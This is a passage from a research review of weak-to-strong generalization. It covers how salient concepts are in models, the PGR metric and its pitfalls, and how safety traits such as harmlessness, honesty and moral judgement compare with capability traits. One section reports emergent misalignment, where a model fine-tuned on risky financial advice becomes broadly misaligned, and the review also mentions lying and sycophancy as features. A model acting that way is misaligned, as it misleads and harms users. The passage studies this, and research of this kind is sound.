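The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further. If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 5 and the probe follows A. For a feature present in half of the texts, the squared length equals the variance it contributes to the activations. The probe's behavior fits the tendency Lampinen and colleagues found in new classifiers trained on ambiguous labels.

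Fine-tuning was harder to predict. Its feature strengths had a rank correlation of 0.63 with activation differences averaged over the passage, and 0.85 with differences at the token just before the answer. The strengths for probes and for fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.63 with each other, so salience partly depends on the method used to elicit a concept. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but barely affected the probe.

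Assigning each feature a single strength also can't explain every result. A model fine-tuned to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones sorted by mood, but when the pairing was confident and sad against hedged and happy, it sorted by confidence. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave nearly every text the same label.

Adding counterexamples helped the model learn the weaker feature, and the effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. This agrees with the Bayesian formula, in which each label adds evidence. It also makes the percentages in the earlier studies hard to compare, because 0.1% is ten examples in a set of 10,000 but two in a set of 2,000.

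The study needs replication. AI agents ran most of the experiments, and the author is about 80% confident that the overall story is correct but thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong. A good place to start would be the finding that lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, because it matters for how safety traits rank.

### Narrow and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment can be seen as another case in which two rules fit the data. An assistant fine-tuned on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money or about everything. Asking it about other subjects shows which rule it learned. Models often adopt the broad rule, at least to some extent.

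*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares the general solution with a narrow one, which Soligo and colleagues obtained by penalizing the model for changing its answers outside the training domain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite the paper as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower training loss for the same size of change to the model, and more stable if slightly perturbing that change raises the loss less.

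Suppose the broad rule needs a change of length 2 to reach a certain loss and the narrow rule needs a change of length 4. A penalty on the squared length would be four times as large for the narrow rule (16 against 4), so training would push the model toward the broad rule even though both fit the data equally well.

These measures avoid the circularity because researchers obtain both solutions and compare them, instead of inferring which is easier from the one that training finds. But researchers can use them only after training, and only if someone has already thought of the competing rule. With these measures, they can explain why a model generalized broadly, but they can't predict it from the base model.

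Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning rate schedule could make training reach a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant model, on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run fitted the financial data better and was also better aligned elsewhere. The largest alignment difference in such a pair was about 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. The larger difference was therefore probably noise, and none of the schedules produced a clearly narrower model. This experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

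They also found that activations on the test questions, measured before the narrow fine-tuning in either the pretrained model or the original assistant, explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmless or aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. These activations help predict which questions will draw misaligned answers, but they don't show in advance whether the model will learn the broad rule or the narrow one.

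## Do the measures predict what weak labels recover?

Hardly anyone has checked, concept by concept, whether a salience measure predicts how much of the performance gap weak labels close. Most of the evidence is either averages over many tasks or predictors that depend on the supervisor and the data as much as on the student.

### Early experiments on salience

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran three experiments on salience alongside their main weak-to-strong results. One compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks. Prompts with no examples or with five gold-labelled examples worked badly for most model sizes, but for the largest models five examples came close to full fine-tuning on many tasks. Replacing the gold labels in the prompts with weak labels lowered accuracy, but the largest students still did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, or better.

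As models grew, prompts brought out the concepts more easily and weak labels in a prompt worked better. Both trends could arise simply because larger models are better at most things. The published curves are averages over the seven tasks, so they don't show whether weak labels recovered most on the tasks that were easiest to prompt. Burns and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included versions of many of these tasks, and that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

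Another experiment was designed to raise salience directly. Before training on weak labels for reward modelling, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, including those that people had ranked worst. This extra training used no preference labels, yet it raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also helped models trained on gold labels, and the PGR gain is measured against that higher ceiling.

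This is better causal evidence than the prompting results, because the researchers changed the student and kept the weak labels the same. But they didn't measure whether the preference had become more salient. The extra text may have taught the student something about good replies instead, since some of the replies came from people or from stronger models. Training on the same amount of unrelated text would show how much of the gain depends on the text being relevant.

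The remaining experiment used linear probes on the model's final activations, and averaged over a subset of the language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy on gold labels |
|---|---|
| Gold-label probe on the base model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a gold-label probe | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on gold labels | 82% |

Weak fine-tuning therefore closed 60% of the ten-point gap between probing and full fine-tuning. Probing the weakly trained model's activations, at 78% accuracy, was also noticeably more accurate than the model's own answers, so the concept had become more decodable without becoming fully dominant.

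Weak training changes salience, so salience isn't a fixed property of the student. But the 78% can't be used as a forecast, because it comes from a probe trained after weak training. A full comparison would also need a probe for the supervisor's errors, which may have become easier to decode too.

Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. In initial experiments with different kinds of error, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate. Both results fit the idea that it matters how salient the concept is relative to the errors, but neither provides a number that someone could compute for a new task.

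### What probes trained on weak labels can do

If weak labels work because the truth is prominent in the student's activations, a simple probe trained on the same labels should also beat the supervisor. A strongly regularized probe can't easily fit scattered errors, so it should mostly pick up the prominent concept. EleutherAI tested this on the 21 datasets where Llama 3 8B had recovered some of the gap through fine-tuning.

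It trained probes on the activations halfway through the model. One kind was logistic regression. The other, k-nearest neighbours, labels a text according to the 50 training texts with the most similar activations. EleutherAI used them in three ways:

- as classifiers, in place of a fine-tuned student
- as filters, dropping the 10% of training texts where the probe disagreed most with the weak label
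- as labellers, fine-tuning the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's

All of these did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, though they occasionally beat it on individual datasets. Changing the layer or the regularization strength did not clearly improve performance. With k-nearest neighbours, averaging over more than 50 neighbours steadily lowered performance on most datasets.

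This counts against probes as a way of training on weak labels, but not necessarily as a measure. A gold-label probe could score ten points below the fine-tuned student on every dataset and still rank the datasets in the right order. EleutherAI doesn't report how probe performance and PGR correlate across its datasets, so we don't know whether probes rank them correctly. The results do weaken the simple explanation that fine-tuning succeeds just because the truth is linearly prominent. Fine-tuning seems to use something that a probe on one layer misses, so results from linear students, such as those of Yao and colleagues, may not carry over to fine-tuned ones.

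EleutherAI's ordinary training already relied partly on the student's own predictions. Its confidence loss, from Burns and colleagues, mixes the weak label with the student's current prediction after rounding that prediction to 0 or 1. If the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student's prediction rounds to 1, an equal mix gives a training target of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. For the largest gap between student and supervisor in the GPT-4 experiments, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In EleutherAI's smaller models, it beat the standard loss on 16 of 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.135).

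EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Repeating this many times might lead to the labelling most salient to the student, even if it isn't the intended one. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak training may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. If so, the rest of the gap is mostly what the model learns from gold labels, and a low PGR could mean that the model had a lot left to learn rather than that the concept wasn't salient.

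### How similar the two models' errors are

The most direct test across many tasks uses a predictor that compares the supervisor with the student. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, expected a student to gain more from a supervisor that knows different things. Their measure of similarity is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

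Chance agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For yes-or-no questions and accuracies of 80% and 70%, it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If the models actually agree on 81% of the questions, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign instead of their answers, and it needs gold labels to compute chance agreement.

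Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before weak training, they measured the similarity between the supervisor and an initial student, which was the strong model with a newly trained classifier on top. The correlation between similarity and the student's later gain was −0.85 (72% of the variation), so students gained more when the two models' errors differed. The correlation weakened to −0.35 (about 12% of the remaining variation) after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and initial student.

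The gain here is the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy, which can rank tasks differently from PGR. Here are two invented tasks:

| | Initial student | Supervisor | Trained student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 88% | 89% | 91% | 92% | 3 points | 67% |
| Task B | 60% | 70% | 74% | 90% | 14 points | 20% |

The concept in task A looks more salient because a classifier on top of the model already finds most of it and weak labels recover more of the gap. But the gain is much larger on task B, where the student had more room to improve. A student that starts out close to guessing also agrees with its supervisor only slightly more often than by chance. Low similarity to the supervisor and a large gain can therefore both result from a poor initial student, which would explain why the correlation shrinks so much.

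Even the correlation of −0.35 is less certain than one would expect from 180 training runs. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models, so the experiment is closer to 15 observations, one per task, than to 180. A correlation of that size over 15 independent tasks could easily be due to chance. Goel and colleagues also left out three smaller supervisors because training on their labels had made students worse on some tasks, which is the outcome a good predictor most needs to identify.

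They also checked where the weakly trained student's correct answers came from. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and a copy of the student trained on gold labels got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. This must be mostly elicitation, since imitating the supervisor would have given the wrong answer. On questions that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained copy got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. When both were wrong, it was right about 12% of the time, roughly what random differences between training runs would produce.

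So the student also learns things from its supervisor that gold labels didn't bring out, and the concept's salience in the student can't account for them. The ceiling in PGR is therefore not an upper limit. On average, the gold-trained copy was 11.2 points more accurate than the initial student, but a model that was right whenever either the copy or the supervisor was right would have been 14.1 points more accurate.

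### What each model can represent

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a predictor from the activations of the two models. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed activations. For a given set of texts, a model can then produce some labellings easily and others hardly at all. Let P_w be the matrix that keeps the part of a labelling that the weak model can easily produce, let P_s do the same for the strong model, and let y be the gold labels of n texts. Under their assumptions,

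average squared difference between the weakly trained and gold-trained student ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The term (I − P_w)y is what the supervisor gets wrong. Multiplying it by P_s keeps the part of those errors that the student can easily reproduce, which is the only part that does lasting harm.

In their toy example, one of the student's activations equals the gold label exactly, while the supervisor's version contains noise. When noise makes up 40% of the variance, the supervisor's average squared error is 0.40. Of this, 0.16 comes from consistently predicting values too close to zero, and 0.24 comes from the noise. The student copies the bias toward zero but not the noise, so its error on new inputs is 0.16.

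The student does this even though it fits the supervisor's labels, including the noise, almost perfectly during training. It fits the noise with many random activations, which take unrelated values on new inputs and so have little effect there. This is called benign overfitting, and it offers an explanation for students' resistance to errors that doesn't depend on stopping training early.

To predict performance without gold labels, Xue and colleagues replace the last formula with ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which reflects the worst case over all possible labellings. They tested this score on eight datasets:

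| Tasks | Student | Supervisors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | linear model on activations |
| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | linear classifier on activations |
| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | full fine-tuning |

They report strong rank correlations between the score and the student's error in all three settings. For smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the score worked much better than the size of their activations. However, the score has four adjustable settings, and with full fine-tuning the researchers tried up to 98 combinations for each dataset and reported the best. Choosing the best requires gold labels to measure the students' errors. Even the worst combinations gave correlations of around 0.6, so the result doesn't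 depend entirely on this choice.

A bigger limitation for measuring salience is that each comparison keeps the student and the dataset fixed and changes only the supervisor. The score can help someone choose a supervisor, but it can't predict which concept weak labels will recover. Once y is removed from the formula, sentiment and length get the same score on a given set of film reviews.

The version with y could tell them apart. With gold labels for both concepts on the same texts, researchers could compute how much of each concept the supervisor would miss and how much of that loss would carry over to the student. Xue and colleagues similarly suggest computing the score from activations related to a single topic, such as honesty.

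They also measure the student's error rather than PGR. A better supervisor provides better labels and so usually produces a better student. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the score detecting good supervisors, which is useful but has little to do with whether the student outperforms its supervisor.

### Texts that are easy and hard at once

What weak labels recover can depend on the data, even when both models and the concept stay the same. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. In film reviews, the word "awful" might be an easy pattern, and a disappointed tone without any such word might be a hard one. A supervisor that knows only the word will correctly label reviews that have both the word and the tone. From enough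 of these reviews, the student can learn to recognize the tone and use it to label reviews that don't contain "awful".

The predictor is overlap density, meaning the share of texts that contain both patterns. Nobody knows in advance which texts these are, so Shin and colleagues estimate it without gold labels:

1. Find the texts on which the supervisor is least confident, and treat them as having only the hard pattern.
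2. Compare the vector representation of every other text with those of the hard texts. The ones that match a hard text most closely count as having both patterns, and the rest as having only the easy one.

They used 19 language datasets from EleutherAI's collection, with a half-billion-parameter model as the supervisor and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as the student. Within each dataset, they varied the share of overlapping texts in the training set from 0 to 100%. The student generally improved more over its supervisor as the share rose. It could do worse than the supervisor when there were too few overlapping texts or too many mistakes in detecting them, but it approached the ceiling when there were enough overlapping texts.

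Changing the training data is a stronger test than correlating results across existing datasets, because the concept stays the same and so differences between concepts can't explain the result. But adding overlapping texts also means removing others, including those on which the supervisor was unsure and so probably wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cleaner labels and not from the student learning the hard pattern. In a simulation where each text's patterns were known, most of the improvement did occur on texts with only the hard pattern, as expected if the student was learning that pattern.

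Shin and colleagues don't report a correlation computed across the 19 datasets, so it is unclear whether overlap density would explain why one task has a higher PGR than another. Their results do imply that no measure based only on the student could fully predict PGR, because the same concept in the same model can be easy or hard to recover depending on which texts the supervisor labels.

### A proxy that ranks two datasets wrongly

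Some measures describe how much regularity a model has learned overall, without referring to the task. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, shows how such a measure can mislead. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning that the test data differ systematically from the training data.)

Li trained a four-layer language model on artificial sequences of 64 tokens. The task was to decide whether two tokens belonged to the same group. Most of each sequence was a background pattern, and any information useful for the task was in the last six tokens. In dataset A, the background was very regular, but only 10% of the endings were informative. In dataset B, the background was less regular and 95% were informative. The proxy was a compression score based mainly on how well the model predicted new sequences from its own dataset.

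The model trained on A had the better compression score in all three runs, because a regular background is easy to predict. Li then trained probes on the frozen activations of both models and tested them on sequences with altered backgrounds. The model trained on B did better in two of the three runs, having learned more of what the task required even though it had learned less overall.

In this experiment, the compression score failed as a proxy for the probe's accuracy. That is a reason to be cautious about measures such as pretraining loss, but it isn't evidence against probes as predictors, because the probe's accuracy was the outcome. In Yao and colleagues' checkpoints, pretraining loss also tended to track student accuracy less closely than a probe for the task did. The share of variance that a feature explains could fail in a similar way if most of a model's variance is unrelated to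 the task.

Li designed the data to produce the reversal, so the experiment shows that the ranking can be wrong but not how often this happens in practice. It also used no weak labels.

### How a correlation with PGR can mislead

None of the three predictor studies correlates its measure with PGR across tasks. That would be the obvious next step, but some properties of PGR can produce a correlation even if salience plays no part.

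One problem with PGR is that its denominator depends on task difficulty. Suppose weak training always makes the student two points more accurate than its supervisor. On an easy sentiment task, the ceiling may be only 4 points above the supervisor, which gives a PGR of 50%. On a hard mathematics task, it may be 20 points above, which gives 10%. Any measure that correlates with difficulty would then appear to predict PGR, although the student improved by the same amount on both tasks.

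Difficulty also affects the labels, because a supervisor makes fewer mistakes on an easy task, which leaves the student fewer wrong labels to imitate. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, PGR on language tasks rose with the size of the supervisor, even though the student and the concepts were the same.

The denominator can also be so small that PGR is mostly noise. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about one point. If the true accuracies are 88% for the supervisor, 89% for the student and 90% for the ceiling, PGR is 50%. Measuring the supervisor one point too low changes it to 67%, and measuring it one point too high changes it to 0%. When the true accuracies are 70%, 80% and 90%, the same errors change PGR only to 52% or 47%. EleutherAI's graph of the probe results leaves out some extremely low PGRs. The post doesn't explain why they were so low, but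 small denominators would produce values like these.

The supervisor's accuracy appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR, and overestimating it lowers PGR. A predictor that uses the same accuracy estimate, as error similarity does, could therefore correlate with PGR through shared measurement error alone.

PGR also depends on when training stops. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best point (which can only be identified with gold labels) raised PGR on language tasks by about 15 points compared with training to the end. Two studies could therefore report quite different PGRs for the same concept and weak labels.

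A safer analysis would drop the fraction, predict the student's accuracy from the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, and then check whether adding the salience measure improves the prediction. This would take more tasks than most studies have used. With 21 datasets, even a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

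### The evidence for each measure

No known study tests whether codelength, label-free recovery or prominence in a sparse autoencoder predicts what weak labels recover. Codelength has the best indirect support, because it predicted which of two features a model would use when trained on correct labels. The predictors that have been tested directly mostly describe the data or the relation between supervisor and student, rather than how salient a concept is in the student.

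| Measure | Gold labels needed? | Tested against weak-label results? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Yes | Across pretraining checkpoints, not across concepts | Yao and colleagues: explained 44 to 90% of the variation in student accuracy early in pretraining |
| Label count or codelength | Yes | No known test | Unknown |
| Prompting accuracy | For scoring | Only as an average over seven tasks | Burns and colleagues: prompting and weak labels in prompts both worked better in larger models |
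| Label-free recovery | For scoring | No known test | Unknown |
| Prominence in a sparse autoencoder | Usually, to find the feature | No known test | Unknown |
| Similarity of errors | Yes | 15 tasks, 12 pairs of models | Goel and colleagues: correlation with gain of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap |
| Overlap of representations | Only to tune its settings | 8 datasets, 200 supervisors | Xue and colleagues: strong rank correlation with student error, but can't compare concepts on the same texts |
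| Overlap density | No | Within 19 datasets, one pair of models | Shin and colleagues: students generally improved as it rose, with no correlation reported across tasks |

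## How safety traits rank against capability traits

A direct ranking would apply several salience measures to both kinds of trait in one base model. The benchmark results in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* are probably the closest to this, covering mathematical correctness, truthfulness, and helpfulness and harmlessness combined. But the mathematics results come from an 8-billion-parameter model and the other two sets from a 70-billion-parameter model, so differences between the traits could be due to model size. Any wider ranking has to draw on studies with different models, datasets and baselines. Safety traits don't consistently rank above or below capability traits in those studies, and results for a single trait can vary a lot between datasets.

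### The assistant trained with ICM labels

The result that most favours safety traits comes from the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment in the same paper, which had four steps:

1. The researchers took 5,000 pairs of replies and used ICM to label the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" for each pair.
2. They fine-tuned the Claude 4 Sonnet base model on these labels to make a reward model, and made a second reward model from production-grade human labels.
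3. They trained one assistant against each reward model, for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and instruction following.
4. They gave both assistants the prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and had a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus score the replies.

The assistant trained with ICM labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The paper gives the category scores only in a chart. This assistant also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat prompts.

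This comparison is between two sources of labels, not two traits. Suppose ICM's labels were 85% accurate on both safety and mathematics, while the human labels were 80% accurate on safety and 95% on mathematics. The ICM assistant would then do better on safety and worse on mathematics, even though both traits were equally easy for the base model. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better on mathematics and code.

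In another experiment that fits this explanation, they fine-tuned Llama base models on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy on Alpaca was 65.2%, almost the same as with ordinary human labels and lower than with ICM. They suggest that the human data used to train commercial assistants limits how well those assistants judge helpfulness and harmlessness.

Tests of the reward models show a less clear pattern. Reward models trained on 5,000 ICM-labeled pairs averaged 69% on RewardBench for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Human labels did slightly worse than ICM with Haiku but better with Sonnet. On the two hardest test sets, one of difficult chat prompts and one of mathematics, most reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Human labels helped with difficult chat as well as mathematics, so their advantage may depend on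 difficulty rather than on whether a trait concerns safety.

The experiment also can't separate honesty from harmlessness, because a single claim covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reinforcement learning tasks had no separate safety category, so the safety scores partly depend on how well each assistant applied what it had learned elsewhere.

### What weak labels recover

The older evidence seems to point the other way. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that students recovered much less of the gap on human preferences than on language tasks. But when students had to find the best move in chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors. They could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size, but for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less.

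Choosing a chess move is a capability, but with a very weak supervisor the results on chess were no better than those on human preferences. The language tasks, where PGR was often above 50% for the largest students, included several datasets of moral judgements. The three families of tasks therefore don't divide neatly into safety and capability.

The low figure for human preferences was also partly due to the training method. Extra training on the text of the conversations, combined with stopping at the best point, raised PGR on preferences to 30–40%, which Burns and colleagues describe as competitive with the other two families.

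Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, provide newer figures and separate harmlessness from helpfulness. They used three preference datasets for each trait. These are their results for ordinary weak training, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant as the supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter one as the student:

| Dataset | Trait | Supervisor | Student | Gold-trained model | PGR |
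|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 73% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 89.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | 70.0% | 73.1% | 72.5% | 123% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 85.9% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 146% |

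On average, the student beat its supervisor by 3.0 points on harmlessness and 2.2 points on helpfulness. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, it gained 0.6 points on harmlessness and lost 1.0 on helpfulness. The student did better on harmlessness in both families, but the differences are small, given that accuracies typically varied by about half a point between training runs. Helpfulness isn't a pure capability trait either, although a reply usually has to be correct to be helpful.

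The PGRs are hard to use. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97%, the gold-trained model 88.05% and the student 88.79%, which gives a PGR of about 1,000%. In both families, the student beat the gold-trained model on two of the three harmlessness datasets, so the gold-trained model wasn't a ceiling. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, a Llama model trained on gold labels from RAIL scored 96.5%, compared with 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels.

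Le and colleagues mainly tested whether a trait learned from one dataset carries over to another. Models trained on gold labels from a different dataset scored an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on the target dataset. Splitting their figures by trait gives a loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The smaller loss for harmlessness might mean that the harmlessness datasets all lead the model to much the same concept, as we would expect if the concept were salient. But part of the difference comes from the odd results on PKU-SafeRLHF. Without transfers to that dataset, the loss for harmlessness is 5.9 points.

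Because the Llama models were already assistants, their earlier safety training could explain why harmlessness did well. The results are therefore weak evidence of how salient harmlessness is in a base model.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested three other properties people want from a trustworthy model. They used Pythia models, mainly a 14-million-parameter supervisor and a 410-million-parameter student.

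The fairness task was to predict from census data whether a person had a high income. Fairness was measured by the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model put in the high-income group. A student trained on ordinary weak labels was no fairer than its supervisor. Adding a fairness penalty to the supervisor's training made both models fairer, but the student was fairer than its supervisor only when its own training included the penalty too.

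Robustness to unusual writing styles, such as film reviews with Shakespearean words, improved from supervisor to student in every version of the experiment. Privacy, measured by how much of a set of private emails each model reproduced, did not improve in any version. Even with privacy protection in both stages of training, the student reproduced 26% of the emails and the supervisor 14%.

These results show that weak labels don't automatically produce every desirable property, but they aren't evidence that robustness is a salient concept and fairness and privacy are not. Robustness here means accuracy on altered inputs, so a more capable model should be better at it. Fairness is a statistic of all the model's predictions taken together, so no single label expresses it. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so even the model trained on gold labels was no more private than the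 small supervisor.

### Moral judgement and mathematics in the same base model

The best comparison within one base model combines two papers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which the original ICM experiments used for mathematics. Its data included the ETHICS benchmark, which divides moral judgement into several kinds.

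For everyday morality, such as whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 65% zero-shot to 86% with ICM. It rose from about 58% to 80% for judgements about justice and about duties (deontology), but only from 52% to 60% for utilitarian judgements about which of two situations is more pleasant. For mathematical correctness, it rose from 48% to 77%. With ICM, the model was therefore less accurate on mathematics than on most of the moral judgements, but more accurate than on the utilitarian ones.

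The spread within ethics is larger than the difference between everyday morality and mathematics. It also appears in Mistral 7B, another base model, where everyday morality reached 96% and utilitarian judgement only 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues think utilitarian judgement is harder because it requires weighing consequences for several people. That is plausible for policy questions, but many of the benchmark's pairs may be close calls. One example is whether playing with a little brother is more pleasant if he giggles or if it tires him out enough for a nap.

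The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because the moral figures are the accuracy of ICM's labels, while the mathematics figure is the test accuracy of a model fine-tuned on such labels. The moral judgements also lack a comparable upper bound, because Alizadeh and colleagues describe their human-label baseline as starting from assistants instead of base models. On mathematics, ICM came within about a point of gold labels. Without a matching figure for ethics, 80% on justice could be close to the best the model can do or well below it.

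Another of their tests shows how honesty and harmlessness can conflict. It contains statements that a group has a certain human right, such as the right to equal pay, and counts an error when the model marks one false. Base models made errors on 12.0% of statements, assistants on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. The researchers treat these errors as signs of social bias. But many people are denied their rights, so a model that marks such a statement false may be describing the world accurately. Errors were much rarer when the statement said that the group *should* have the right, which suggests that the models were partly treating the original statements as factual claims. ICM may have lowered the error rate by settling on the moral reading of the statements.

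### Truth, harm and refusal inside the model

Honesty also differs from truthfulness. Burns and colleagues define honesty as reporting what one believes and truthfulness as saying what is true, so a model that repeats a misconception it has learned is honest but not truthful. TruthfulQA and most truth probes test only whether a model can identify true statements, an ability that honesty requires but that doesn't by itself make a model honest.

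Evidence from activations suggests that pretraining already produces a strong representation of truth. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the assistants made from them. They gave each model simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and found a direction for truth by subtracting the model's average activations on the false statements from its average on the true ones. This direction was highly similar in the base model and the assistant. Moving the assistant's activations along the base model's direction could also change whether the assistant judged a statement true or false.

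The same kind of subtraction, applied to harmful and harmless instructions, gave a refusal direction in both the base model and the assistant, but the two directions differed. The assistant's direction worked in the base model, while the base model's had only a limited effect in the assistant. Refusing harmful requests therefore seems to depend much more on assistant training than judging truth does.

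This doesn't mean that base models fail to represent harm, because a base model could represent a request as dangerous and still continue the text with an answer, as many documents do. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in their in-context learning curves, where the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had higher priors for harmful behaviours than the assistant did.

The evidence from inside models is mixed even for honesty. In Redwood Research's contests between pairs of features, lying was among the weakest features in Qwen3-1.7B. Perhaps a small model easily represents whether "Paris is in France" is true but has more trouble representing that a writer is lying, which requires tracking what the writer believes. If so, honesty would rank well below truth. We can't settle this with Du and colleagues' comparison, because it measures how similar the directions are, not how many labels a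 probe needs to find them.

### What could distort the ranking

Preference labels are noisy, and noise lowers the highest accuracy that anyone can measure. If a random share e of the test labels is wrong,

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

ICM scores 68% on Alpaca, where the test labels are majority votes of four people. Nobody knows how often those votes are wrong, but if a fifth of them were, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 68%. ICM's Alpaca result would then be slightly better than the 77% on mathematics.

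PGR is less sensitive to this problem. Random errors in the test labels shrink every accuracy difference by the same factor, 1 − 2e, which cancels out of the fraction. But errors in the gold *training* labels can lower the gold-trained model's accuracy and raise PGR. This may be how Le and colleagues' student models beat the gold-trained model. The supervisor's predictions smooth over some of the random disagreements between annotators, so they could be easier to learn from than the original labels.

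Other datasets are too easy. EleutherAI dropped four for this reason, three of them from ETHICS. Even the small supervisor had an AUROC above 0.999 on them, which probably reflects some pattern in the data rather than a near-perfect grasp of ethics. Dropping them left mostly capability tasks in the average.

Harmlessness has the same problem. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a 70-million-parameter Pythia model reached 92.45% on the CAI-Harmless dataset after training on about 4,000 gold labels. Le and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 72.5% on Anthropic Harmless. A model more than a hundred times smaller is unlikely to represent harm better, so the trait's apparent ease depends heavily on how the dataset was built.

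Length is one pattern a model could use to pick the preferred reply. In Le and colleagues' harmlessness datasets, the preferred reply was the longer one in only 34 to 43% of pairs, perhaps because refusals are short. Always choosing the shorter reply would be right up to 66% of the time (on RAIL). In the helpfulness datasets, the preferred reply was longer in 56 to 59% of pairs, so length was a weaker clue. This difference could explain some of the advantage of harmlessness.

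Judging a trait is also different from acting on it. Most of the figures here come from tasks in which a model judges statements or replies that someone else wrote, but people mainly want assistants that behave honestly and harmlessly. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure behaviour. Human raters scored small models trained with its method 7.9% higher on safety and 2.7% higher on helpfulness than models trained with PKU-RLHF, an existing method. As with the Claude assistants, this compares two training methods, so it doesn't show that safety was easier to bring out than helpfulness. PKU-RLHF might just have left more room for improvement on safety.

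Finally, recent base models have been trained on a lot of text written by assistants. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online, including polite refusals of harmful requests. A base model could learn from this text to recognize the kind of reply an assistant company would approve of. Harmlessness would then really be salient in that model, but for a reason that may not apply to a new safety trait that no existing assistant displays. The ICM paper notes that the pairs used to train the Claude assistant weren't in its pretraining data, which rules out memorized answers but not general familiarity with assistants.

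### The reported figures together

In this table, a dash means that the studies discussed here give no comparable figure.

| Trait | Model | Labels a probe needs | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | SAE prominence | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 65% | – | 86% | – | – |
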